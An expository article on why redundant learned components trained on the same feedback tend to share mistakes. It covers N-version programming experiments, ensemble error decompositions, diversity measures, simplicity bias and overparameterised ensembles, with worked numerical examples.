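# Diversity among redundant learned components trained on one shared signal

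## Redundant components and the problem of shared mistakes

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task whose answers are combined into one, usually by averaging or voting. People build ensembles for the same reason that engineers put more than one pump in a cooling system, which is that the others can compensate when one fails. This works only to the extent that the models make mistakes on different inputs. If ten models all make the same mistake on an input, combining their answers is no better than using one model for that input.

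In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, describing Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended having "separate and independent computers" (people, in those days) do the same calculation, and thought the check stronger still if they used different methods. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, cites the passage as the first suggestion of its kind. Lardner could tell people to use different methods, but it is harder to make learned models differ because their methods come from training, and developers usually train them all on the same feedback.

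### Components and the signal they share

A component is a learned part that produces its own answer to the task, such as one neural network in an ensemble or one language model on a committee. For example, a component might be a network that reads X-ray images and outputs the probability that a bone is broken. The network has many adjustable values, called weights, which start out random. A developer collects images that doctors have already labeled "broken" or "sound" and chooses a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the doctors' label. For each batch of images, a program computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. It then moves every weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. After many thousands of steps,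 the network's outputs mostly match the labels.

This procedure corrects a network only against the doctors' marks, whether or not the bone is really broken. If a developer trains five networks on the same marks, those marks are their shared signal, the single source of feedback from which they all learn. In other settings the shared signal is rewards, or preferences, which are records of which of two answers people liked better. If the doctors regularly overlooked one kind of hairline fracture, all five networks will tend to overlook it too, so counting their votes will not correct the mistake. The better the networks have learned from the marks, the more reliably they will overlook the fracture.

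### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three components answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each is wrong on 10% of inputs. The vote fails when at least two of them are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, and all three with probability 0.001, so the vote fails on 2.8% of inputs. With five such components, it fails on about 0.9%. But three identical components make the same mistakes, so their vote fails on 10% of inputs, as often as one component alone.

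Real cases lie in between. Suppose all three components are wrong together on 5% of inputs, because the signal was wrong there or the input is misleading, and they err independently on the other 95%. Each component still has an error rate of 10%. The vote now fails on about 5.8% of inputs, and the rate never drops below 5% however many components the developer adds. This 5% is the common error, which all components share and which averaging or voting cannot remove.

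For components that output numbers there is an exact formula. Let M components each have an error with mean zero and variance σ², and let ρ be the error correlation between any two of them. Error correlation measures how far two components' errors rise and fall together across inputs, from 1 (in step) through 0 (no linear relation) to negative values (one tends to be too high where the other is too low). The variance of the average error is the sum of M variances, each σ², and M(M − 1) covariances, each ρσ², all divided by M². That gives

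σ²(1/M + ρ(M − 1)/M).

As M grows, the first term goes to zero and the second goes to ρσ². *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies this formula to panels of models that grade other models' answers, and restates it as an effective number of components, M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ). This is the number of components with uncorrelated errors that would reduce the variance by the same amount.

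| Components | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.1 |
| No limit on number | no ceiling | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

Ten components whose errors have a correlation ρ of 0.5 are only as effective as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more components never raises that figure above 2. Once ρ is at all large, lowering it helps far more than adding components. Negative correlation would be better still, since the errors of M components cancel exactly at ρ = −1/(M − 1).

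The formula covers errors that average to zero over the inputs. If every component's output is too high by the same constant amount, averaging does not reduce that offset. The formula also does not apply directly to voting, because the correlations between pairs of components do not determine how often a majority of them are wrong on the same input.

Afrin and Shihab show that the components' answers alone do not reveal their common error. Each component's error can be written as c + u, where c is common to all components and u is its own. Averaging the answers leaves c unchanged and shrinks only the variance of u, while the spread of the answers around their average depends only on u. Suppose the true values were higher by some amount that varies from input to input, and every component's error were lower by the same amount. The scores would be the same. Five networks that agree a bone is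 intact could therefore give the same scores whether they are right or have all missed a fracture. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence about the truth or a further assumption about the errors.

This section distinguishes five terms. Redundancy means that components have the same task, so one could replace another. Disagreement means that components give different answers to the same input, regardless of which is right. Independence means that learning that one component is wrong on an input does not change the probability that another is wrong on it. Specialisation means that components have different tasks or handle different inputs, so they are not meant to cover for each other's mistakes. Diversity is the average loss of the components minus the loss of their combined answer, so it measures the gain from combining them.

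### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Assuming that redundant components fail independently is much easier than checking it. The best-known check comes from software engineering. A spare copy of a hardware part protects against wear, but a spare copy of a program contains the same bugs as the original. In the 1970s Avizienis and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) therefore developed N-version programming. Separate people write N versions of a program from one specification, and a voting step compares the outputs. If the versions fail independently, the probability that the whole system fails shrinks roughly as the Nth power of one version's failure probability. By the mid-1980s pairs of separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg.

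Knight and Leveson tested the assumption statistically in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a Pascal program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same requirements document and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs. They compared the 241 yes-or-no values that each version computed with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy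 as a failure.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst still got more than 99% of the inputs right. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that, if failures were independent, two or more versions should fail together on 127 of the million inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. The test statistic was 100.5, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

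Some pairs of versions failed together far more often than the pooled figure suggests. In the million tests, one Virginia version failed on 323 inputs and one Irvine version on 936. If their failures had been independent, they should have failed together about 0.3 times. Instead, the Irvine version failed on all 323 inputs that defeated the Virginia version, although the two programmers were strangers working on opposite coasts.

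Some of the causes were ordinary reasoning errors. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested, as one hypothesis among several, that some parts of any problem are harder than others. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had already used and debugged.

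If the same inputs are hard for every version, that would be enough to make the versions fail together, even without any contact between the programmers. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version fails on a hard input with probability one half, independently of the others, and that no version fails on any other input. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two given versions would fail together on 0.0025% of them. They actually fail together on 0.25%, a hundred times as often.

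### The dispute

Avizienis and several of his former students rejected the result. Avizienis wrote that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", with no documented rules for keeping the teams apart, and so had not tested N-version programming as UCLA practised it. Others in the group said 200 acceptance tests were far too few. They also cited their own UCLA study, in which the teams removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

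Around 1990, Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, lower than in any UCLA experiment that had published one, so low quality was a poor explanation for the shared failures. Programs from different universities also failed together, which leaks between classmates could not explain. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ. Their most telling point was that counting identical faults does not show how often a vote will be defeated, because that depends on failures that coincide. In the 1986 data, four programmers had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. Conversely, Brilliant, Knight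 and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors could produce correlated failures, because certain special cases in the input caused trouble in various parts of the solution.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on the narrow question of whether the versions failed independently. A NASA-led group, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, studied twenty versions of an aerospace program written by sixty programmers from four universities, and according to Knight and Leveson those failures were not independent either. The complaint about using students has more force, and Knight and Leveson conceded that all the university experiments shared that weakness. But nobody had data showing that professionals would make fewer mistakes in common.

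Their figures show a large gain from redundancy, and they never claimed otherwise. A majority vote of three versions failed, on average, on about 40 inputs in a million, against 700 for a single version. The published failure rates imply that the vote would have failed on about one in a million if the versions had failed independently. Voting therefore cut failures about seventeenfold, rather than the more than six hundredfold expected under independence. Anyone who had certified an aircraft by assuming independence would have been badly wrong about its safety, but right to prefer three versions to one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) came to much the same view after reviewing the field in *Modelling software design diversity*. They judged the assumption of independence untenable and found clear evidence of some gain over a single version, but concluded that the size of that gain is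 hard to establish for any particular system.

The finding also holds for programs written by AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents and counted 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider set of problems and found that the gain from voting was less than half of what it would have been with independent failures.

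Littlewood and colleagues observe that different ways of working lead to different programs, but these programs may still fail on the same inputs, and only a difference in failures protects the system. In an ensemble of networks, the training run corresponds to the way of working and the trained weights to the program. Two networks can have entirely different weights and still misread the same X-rays. Networks also tend to start with less diversity than Knight and Leveson's students, who had different teachers and chose their own algorithms. The members of a typical ensemble have the same architecture, training examples and loss, and often differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they receive the data.

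## How diversity is defined and how it reduces error

Only some differences between components improve the combined answer, so a useful definition of diversity has to start from the error of that answer. In the simplest case, each component predicts a number, the loss is the squared error, and the combined answer is the average of the predictions.

### The ambiguity decomposition

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation for this case. Let y be the target, f_i the prediction of component i, and f̄ the average of all the predictions. A component's error is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the target:

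f_i − y = (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Squaring both sides gives

(f_i − y)² = (f_i − f̄)² + 2(f_i − f̄)(f̄ − y) + (f̄ − y)².

Now average this over the components. The middle term vanishes, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_i − y)² − average of (f_i − f̄)².

The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its components minus the ambiguity, which is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. Suppose the target is 10 and three components predict 8, 11 and 14. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. The mean prediction is 11, so the ensemble's squared error is 1. The squared distances from 11 are 9, 0 and 9, so the ambiguity is their average, 6, and 7 − 6 = 1.

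Ambiguity is never negative, so the ensemble's squared error is never larger than the average of its components' squared errors. The ensemble can still do worse than its best component. If the target had been 8, the first component would have been exactly right and the ensemble's error would have been 9.

The ambiguity would be 6 whatever the target was, because y does not appear in it. A developer can therefore measure it on unlabeled inputs. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to decide which examples to label next. They trained five networks to learn a square wave, starting from a single example, and at each step added whichever of 800 random inputs had the highest ambiguity. These ensembles had significantly lower error than ensembles trained on randomly chosen examples. The method makes sense because the average individual error is always at least as large as the ambiguity, so some components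 must be wrong where ambiguity is high. Low ambiguity does not show that the components are right, because it does not measure an error they all share.

### Why raising ambiguity can fail

After deriving the formula, Krogh and Vedelsby wrote "We want the networks to disagree!", on the condition that the individual errors do not rise. This condition is hard to meet because both terms come from the same predictions. In the example above, changing the third prediction from 14 to 20 raises the ambiguity from 6 to 26, but it also raises the average individual error from 7 to 35, so the ensemble's error goes up from 1 to 9. Predictions of 9, 10 and 11 have an ambiguity of only 0.67, but their average is exactly right.

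Krogh and Vedelsby also tried to raise ambiguity by training five small networks on 200 examples of the square wave and withholding a different subset from each. This should make each network less accurate but also make the networks disagree more. In the runs they reported, withholding 40 examples from each network gave the same ensemble error as withholding none. In other set-ups the error sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and they concluded that it was unclear when the method would help.

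However, using less accurate components can make an ensemble more accurate. In *Learning with ensembles*, Sollich and Krogh exactly solved a simple model of an ensemble of linear learners and found that large ensembles do better with learners that overfit, or fit accidental details of their training data. Overfitting makes each learner less accurate, but averaging many learners removes much of the extra error.

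### Bias, variance and covariance

The ambiguity decomposition describes one set of trained components. Training them again with different random starting weights or a different sample of data would change their predictions. Statisticians therefore divide a single model's expected squared error into bias and variance, which add up to the total if the target contains no random noise. Bias is the squared distance between the target and the model's average prediction over all possible training runs. Variance is the average squared distance of its predictions from that average.

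In 1996 Ueda and Nakano extended this to ensembles that average their predictions. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, state their result, which for M components is

expected squared error = ensemble bias + (1/M) × average variance + (1 − 1/M) × average covariance.

Covariance measures how much two components' predictions rise and fall together from one training run to the next. The last two terms have the same form as the variance formula in the previous section, and averaging does not reduce the first. Suppose the target is 10 and each of three components predicts 11 on average, with a variance of 8 and a covariance of 2 between any two of them. The expected error is 1 + 8/3 + (2/3) × 2 = 5. Adding more components of the same kind lowers it towards 1 + 2 = 3, but not below that.

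### Bias, variance and diversity

Wood and colleagues divide the same error differently:

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity.

Noisy labels add a further term that no model can reduce. For squared error, diversity here is the ambiguity averaged over training runs. In the example, the average bias is 1 and the average variance is 8. Averaging the three predictions halves the variance to 4, so the diversity is also 4, and 1 + 8 − 4 = 5, as before.

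This version also holds for other losses, provided that a single model's expected loss splits into noise, bias and variance, and that the variance term does not depend on the label. Wood and colleagues show that all Bregman divergences meet this condition. These include squared error, cross-entropy (the usual loss for predicted probabilities), the Poisson loss for counts and the Itakura–Saito loss for positive numbers.

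The right way to combine the components' answers depends on the loss, because the combined answer must be the value against which those answers have the smallest average loss. This value is the ordinary mean for squared error, the geometric mean for the Poisson loss, and the harmonic mean for the Itakura–Saito loss. For cross-entropy, it is the geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, which is equivalent to averaging the raw scores that networks convert into probabilities.

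The formula fails for a mismatched combiner because the middle term in the derivation no longer vanishes. Suppose the predictions are again 8, 11 and 20 and the target is 10, but the combiner is the median, 11. The average individual error is 35 and the average squared distance from the median is 30, so the formula gives an ensemble error of 5. The actual error is 1. The difference of 4 is the middle term, which is twice the product of the average deviation from the median (2) and the median's distance from the target (1). This term depends on the target, so no measure computed from the predictions alone can account for it. For a Bregman divergence built from a convex function φ, the corresponding term vanishes for every target only if the slope of φ at the combined answer equals the average of its slopes at the components' answers. For squared error, φ(q) = q² and its slope is 2q, so this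 condition gives the ordinary mean.

The matching combiner makes the formula exact, but it may not give the best predictions. In this example, the median is off by 1 and the mean by 3. Wood and colleagues do not claim that their combiners predict better than others.

They argue that developers should stop trying to maximise diversity. The formula subtracts diversity, but increasing it lowers the expected loss only if bias and variance stay fixed. In one experiment, they trained regression trees (models that predict a number through a series of yes-or-no tests) on Californian house prices, giving each tree its own random resample of the data. When they added more trees, the average bias and variance stayed constant, and the whole improvement came from diversity. When they kept ten trees and let each grow deeper, bias, variance and diversity all changed together. In another experiment, on a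 handwritten-digit task, ensembles of networks with 20 hidden units were much more diverse than ensembles of networks with 100. The ensembles of larger networks still did better because their lower bias and variance outweighed their lower diversity.

If all the components are of the same kind and the combiner matches the loss, diversity cannot exceed the average variance, so at best it cancels the variance and leaves the average bias. For the house prices, nearly all the remaining error of large ensembles was bias. Combining different kinds of model can also reduce bias, because their average predictions may err in different directions.

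### The general definition, applied to probabilities

*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the previous section's definition of diversity, the components' average loss minus the ensemble's loss, to any loss function. A developer can compute it for any method of combining the components' answers, but in some cases it depends on the correct answer as well as on those answers.

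Cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. The combined prediction's loss depends on whether we average the components' probabilities or their raw scores. Suppose one network gives a 90% probability that a bone is broken and another gives 50%. Averaging the probabilities gives 70%. Averaging the raw scores gives 75%, because the odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1 have a geometric mean of 3 to 1.

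| | Bone is broken | Bone is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of the two networks | 0.399 | 1.498 |
| Loss after averaging scores | 0.288 | 1.386 |
| Diversity with averaged scores | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Loss after averaging probabilities | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| Diversity with averaged probabilities | 0.043 | 0.294 |

Averaging scores is the matching combiner for this loss. Diversity is then 0.112 whether the bone is broken or sound, so a developer can compute it without labels. With averaged probabilities, diversity is almost seven times as large if the bone is sound as if it is broken. Wood and colleagues prefer to call this label-dependent quantity "dependency" and keep "diversity" for the label-free one, while Jeffares and colleagues use "diversity" for both. Under either combiner, the ensemble's loss is never higher than the average individual loss. Neither combiner is always better, since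 averaging scores gives a lower loss here than averaging probabilities if the bone is broken, but a higher loss if it is sound.

Jeffares and colleagues also derive a formula for any loss that can be differentiated twice. If each component outputs one number and the combined answer is the mean, then

diversity = average of ½ L″(f_i*) (f_i − f̄)²,

where L″ is the curvature of the loss and f_i* is some point between the component's answer and the mean. The curvature of squared error is 2 everywhere, so the formula reduces to ambiguity. For other losses, the same disagreement has a larger effect where the loss curves more sharply, and that may depend on the label.

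### Right-or-wrong scoring

Counting mistakes uses a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. This loss jumps between the two values, so it has no curvature by which to weight disagreement. Wood and colleagues prove that under this loss, the difference between the average individual error and the ensemble's error depends on the label, however the members' predictions are combined.

For example, three networks might vote "broken", "broken" and "sound", giving a combined answer of "broken". If the bone is broken, the average individual error is 1/3 and the ensemble's error is 0, so diversity is +1/3. If the bone is sound, the average individual error is 2/3 and the ensemble's error is 1, so diversity is −1/3. The votes are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the votes can give both values. The same is true if the combiner chooses "sound", except that the values are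 −2/3 and +2/3. Diversity can therefore be negative under this loss, in which case the ensemble does worse than its components on average.

*"Good" and "Bad" Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles* (Brown and Kuncheva, 2010) derives the exact relation between diversity and error for majority votes between two classes. The majority's error equals the average individual error, minus the share of all votes that disagree with a correct majority (helpful disagreement), plus the share that disagree with a wrong majority (harmful disagreement). In the table below, three voters each answer ten questions and get six right.

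| | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical voters | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 of 10 |
| Helpful disagreement | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 of 10 |
| Harmful disagreement | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 of 10 |

The last two rows have equally accurate voters and the same number of split votes, six, but disagreement halves the majority's errors in one and raises them by half in the other. In each split vote, two voters outvote the third, who is wrong in the helpful case and right in the harmful one. Brown and Kuncheva give the best possible arrangement for three such voters, in which exactly two are right on nine questions and none on the tenth, so the majority is wrong only once. Telling helpful from harmful disagreement requires knowing the right answers, so nobody can do it from the votes alone once a system is in use.

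### Ten measures tested against accuracy

Before these results, researchers had proposed many measures of diversity among classifiers, hoping to use them to build better ensembles. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compared ten of them. One was the share of inputs on which exactly one of two classifiers is right, and another, called double fault, was the share that both get wrong. All ten used only a record of which classifiers were right on which inputs.

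The first experiment simulated the votes of three, five or nine classifiers with about equal accuracy and about the same statistical dependence between every pair. For all ten diversity measures, the rank correlation with the majority vote's improvement over the best single classifier was between 0.94 and 0.99 in absolute value. The next experiment covered all 563 possible patterns of right and wrong answers for three classifiers that are each right on exactly 18 of 30 inputs, without requiring the pairs to be equally dependent. The correlation with the majority vote's accuracy dropped to about 0.5 for nine of the measures and 0.74 for the tenth.

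With trained classifiers the relation was weaker still. One experiment used 14,700 teams of three to diagnose breast tumours, with each classifier given a different subset of ten measurements. No diversity measure had a correlation above 0.38 with the majority vote's improvement over the best member. In further tests with nine classifiers on two other data sets, the average correlations between diversity and accuracy were between 0.08 and 0.30. A few individual correlations were high, up to 0.95 for double fault, but double fault partly measures how often the classifiers are wrong. Shipp and Kuncheva had made the same point about their own study, in which only double fault and one other measure correlated reasonably well with majority-vote accuracy.

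Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that people were right to want diverse classifiers but did not yet know how to measure diversity in a way that helped build them. They cautioned that the gains from voting on the tumour data were small and therefore hard to predict, and they thought other ways of building ensembles might show a stronger relation between diversity and accuracy.

Later work explains much of the result. The same amount of disagreement can help or harm the majority vote, and most of the measures treat the two cases alike. In an extreme example from Kuncheva and Whitaker, two classifiers are always right and a third is always wrong, so the majority is right on every input. One of their measures gives this team the highest possible diversity, but it gives the same score to a team with one classifier that is always right and two that are always wrong, whose majority is wrong on every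 input. Differences in individual accuracy cannot have weakened the correlation in the list of 563 patterns, because every classifier there was equally accurate.

In trained ensembles, the accuracy of individual components also varies. Wood and colleagues compared their measure of diversity with the reduction in classification errors. Diversity accounted for more than 99% of the variation in that reduction when they changed only the number of components, but about 59% when they kept ten trees and changed their depth.

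Lim and Durrant (2020), in *A Diversity-aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy*, combined a diversity measure with average accuracy. They modeled votes as draws from an urn in which each correct vote makes the next one more likely to be correct, by an amount that depends on the components' average error correlation. They tested the model on simulated data and six real data sets, including film reviews and handwritten digits, and reported that it predicted the accuracy of majority votes "ridiculously well". The model assumes that all components are about equally accurate, and it needs labeled data to estimate the correlation. Within those limits, the result is evidence against the more pessimistic reading of Kuncheva and Whitaker, because a diversity measure that predicts little by itself can be very informative once the components' accuracy is known.

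### Weights, features, outputs and errors

All the definitions so far are based on components' outputs. Developers can also compare networks' weights or their internal features, which are the intermediate values a network computes between its input and its answer. Three hard cases show how far these comparisons can mislead. In the second and third, the input is a photograph of a wolf.

| Case | Weights | Internal features | Outputs | Errors | Can combining help? |
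|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network is a copy of the other with its hidden units reordered | Different | Same, in another order | Same | Same | No |
| One network answers "dog", the other "fox" | Usually different | Usually different | Different | Both wrong | Yes, if enough others answer "wolf" |
| Both networks answer "dog" | Can be very different | Can be very different | Same | Both wrong | Not between these two |

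The first case arises because the order of the hidden units in a layer does not matter. Swapping two units, along with all the weights into and out of them, does not change the function the network computes. A layer of 100 hidden units can be ordered in 100! ways, a number with 158 digits, and most of these orders change many of the weights. Two networks can therefore have very different weights and still have zero diversity.

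Measures that record only whether each answer is right or wrong do not capture differences among wrong answers. Suppose five networks label the photograph "wolf", "wolf", "dog", "fox" and "coyote". The most common answer is "wolf", which is correct. If the last three had all answered "dog", the ensemble would have been wrong. Kuncheva and Whitaker's measures cannot distinguish these cases, because both have two right answers and three wrong ones. Numerical predictions can also be wrong in different ways. If the target is 10, predictions of 8 and 12 are each off by 2 but average to 10, while two predictions of 8 average to 8.

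Networks can reach the same wrong answer in different ways. One network might judge an X-ray by the outline of the bone and another by its density, so their features would differ greatly. But if both call a broken bone intact with the same confidence, their diversity on that image is zero. Different features may lead the networks to make different mistakes on other images, but only comparing their errors can show whether they do.

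## Why components trained on one signal come to agree

The networks in an ensemble usually start with different random weights and train separately, but their answers still end up more alike than independent answers would be. This has several causes, and removing one does not remove the others.

### The loss has one best answer

For any given input, one prediction has a lower average squared error than all others. X-rays that look the same to a network can have different labels, because doctors disagree or because they knew something that the image does not show. Let m(x) be the average label of all cases with input x, which statisticians call the conditional mean. The error of a prediction f(x) is then

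f(x) − y = (f(x) − m(x)) + (m(x) − y).

Squaring this and averaging over the labels removes the middle term, as in the ambiguity decomposition, and leaves

average of (f(x) − y)² = (f(x) − m(x))² + variance of the labels.

The prediction affects only the first term, so the loss is lowest when f(x) = m(x). Suppose doctors marked 70 of 100 such X-rays "broken" (1) and 30 "sound" (0). A prediction of 0.7 has an average squared error of 0.21, while predictions of 0.5 and 0.9 both have 0.25. Cross-entropy has the same best prediction. For a predicted probability p, its average is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), whose slope is zero only at p = 0.7.

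This limits how diverse accurate components can be. A component's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest possible loss. For squared error, it equals the average of (f(x) − m(x))². The ambiguity decomposition holds for any target, and with m(x) as the target, ambiguity equals the components' average excess loss minus the ensemble's excess loss. The ensemble's excess loss can't be negative, so ambiguity can't exceed the components' average excess loss. If five networks all come within 0.01 of the lowest possible loss, their ambiguity is at most 0.01, and raising it above 0.01 would require at least one network to have an excess loss above 0.01.

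*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) describes the resulting classical expectation that all components should converge to the same prediction with unlimited data. Disagreement therefore suggests too little data for that kind of input. The argument assumes that the networks can represent m(x) and that training finds it. It also applies only to the average over inputs like those in the training data.

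### Faults in the signal

The average label can be wrong. If doctors recognise the hairline fracture from the earlier example only 20% of the time, the prediction that best fits their labels for such an image is 0.2, and more X-rays labelled by the same doctors will bring the networks closer to 0.2.

Random labeling mistakes do much less harm. If doctors mislabel 10% of all images at random, the average label is 0.9 for a broken bone and 0.1 for a sound one. A network that learns these averages still gives the right answer if it calls everything above 0.5 broken. When the mistakes follow a pattern that the networks can learn from the image, the networks come to share the same error.

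The labels can also be correct but easy to predict for the wrong reason. Suppose nurses put a splint on most patients with an obvious fracture before the X-ray. A network can then predict the label "broken" partly from the splint. Every network trained on these images can learn to do this, so all of them may miss a fracture in a patient without a splint.

### Shared data and hard items

The same inputs also tend to be hard for different components. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained 27 networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The networks differed in their random starting weights and in their batches of photographs. After each epoch, or full pass through the data, they calculated the share of networks that classified each photograph correctly.

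ResNet-50 ended with an error rate of 24%. If the networks had made their mistakes independently, about 76% of them would have been right on a typical photograph, and between 60% and 92% on nearly every photograph. Instead, on most photographs, either almost none or almost all of the networks were right. This pattern appeared within a few epochs and lasted throughout training. As the networks improved, photographs that almost all of them had got wrong became ones that almost all got right. The networks also tended to choose the same wrong label.

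The networks agree even when they train on different photographs. Hacohen and colleagues also split a training set at random into several parts and trained a separate group of networks on each. All the groups learned a common set of test images in almost the same order. Different samples from one source may therefore do little to change which inputs are hard for the components. Similarly, Knight and Leveson's programmers had no contact with one another, but their programs failed on the same inputs.

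### Shared learning tendencies

To compare architectures, Hacohen and colleagues scored each photograph by how early and how reliably the networks learned it. The scores had a correlation of 0.99 between two separate groups of ResNet-50 networks and 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet. The correlation between ResNet-50 and AlexNet was 0.87, even though AlexNet is an older and much weaker network with an error rate of 45%. ResNet-50 first learned the photographs that AlexNet could learn, then harder ones.

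The order depends on both the data and the type of learner. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned one set of images in an order that correlated at only 0.35 with the networks' order. Networks trained on artificial striped patterns, or on real photographs with random labels, did not share an order. Hacohen and colleagues did not explain what makes a photograph easy.

Simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules before complex ones, is probably part of the explanation. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets with features of known simplicity. A single threshold on the simple feature separated the two classes. In a complex feature, the classes alternated in five or seven bands, so separating them required four or six thresholds. Either kind of feature alone was enough to classify every example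 correctly.

To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled feature values among the examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect. This was true even with 249 complex features and one simple one. The researchers found the same bias toward the simple feature with several architectures, training algorithms and scales of random starting weights.

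They also tested it on images that had a handwritten digit at the top and a vehicle at the bottom. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image architectures relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when it could not use the digit.

The bias remained even when the simple feature was less reliable. In one data set, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature could give 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 95% of test examples right.

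Shah and colleagues showed how this removes diversity from ensembles. They added enough noise to the simple feature to limit its accuracy to 75%. Each separately trained network relied on that feature, and all of them misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks also reached only 75%. In a second data set, all the features were equally simple, and they gave the networks so little training data that single networks again reached only about 75%. Networks with different random starts now relied on different features, and combining five of them improved accuracy by about 15%, while combining ten improved it by about 20%. Random starts therefore produced useful diversity only when no feature was simpler than the rest.

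*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) noted that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias relied on partly synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature. The paper gave a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reported that the bias can harm performance on some groups in the data, even when all groups are the same size and there is no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for a network to learn. If all the components in an ensemble are weak on the same group, voting will not help that group.

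The bias is also not inevitable. Shah and colleagues had found that adversarial training, in which a network learns from images deliberately altered to mislead it, did not help. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) reported that it did remove the bias on the digit-and-vehicle images when the alterations affected only the digit. This remedy requires the developer to know which part of the input the networks should rely on less.

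### Large capacity and variation between runs

A model is overparameterised if it has more adjustable values than training examples and can therefore fit every training label exactly. Dern and colleagues show that such models can become more alike as they grow, even though many settings of those values fit the labels equally well.

Their proof uses random feature models, which are simplified networks. Each model makes the prediction

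h(x) = (1/√D) × sum over j of θ_j φ(ω_j, x),

where φ(ω_j, x) is one of D features of the input. The values ω_j are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights θ_j. With N training examples and D greater than N, many sets of weights fit the labels exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the smallest of these sets.

By the main theorem, the average prediction of infinitely many such models equals that of a single model with infinitely many features, for any D greater than N. Each component's prediction therefore varies around the same limit, h_∞(x), which depends on the training data. If the features are Gaussian, the variance of the predictions at a given input is proportional to 1/(D − N − 1). With 12 training examples, increasing the number of features from 200 to 2,000 reduces the variance by a factor of 1,987/187, or about 11. Very large components therefore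 make almost the same predictions and share any error in h_∞.

An ensemble has little advantage over a single model of the same total size, because averaging M models divides the variance by M, and giving one model M times as many features has about the same effect. Dern and colleagues confirmed this for random feature models. They also trained ordinary neural networks on 12,000 examples of California house prices and found that ensembles performed about as well as single networks with the same total number of weights.

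The exact result requires models that minimise squared error with no penalty on large weights, share one training set, and differ only in their random features, which must not take extreme values too often. A small penalty on large weights changes the result only slightly. If the models have fewer features than training examples, an ensemble of them can differ substantially from one very large model. Ordinary networks learn their features during training, so the theorem does not directly apply to them, but it is consistent with Wood and colleagues' finding that ensembles of larger networks were less diverse.

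In these models, the variance among components is their average squared distance from h_∞, so their disagreement measures how much the prediction would change if the model were larger. If several large networks agree that a bone is sound, this suggests only that an even larger network would agree.

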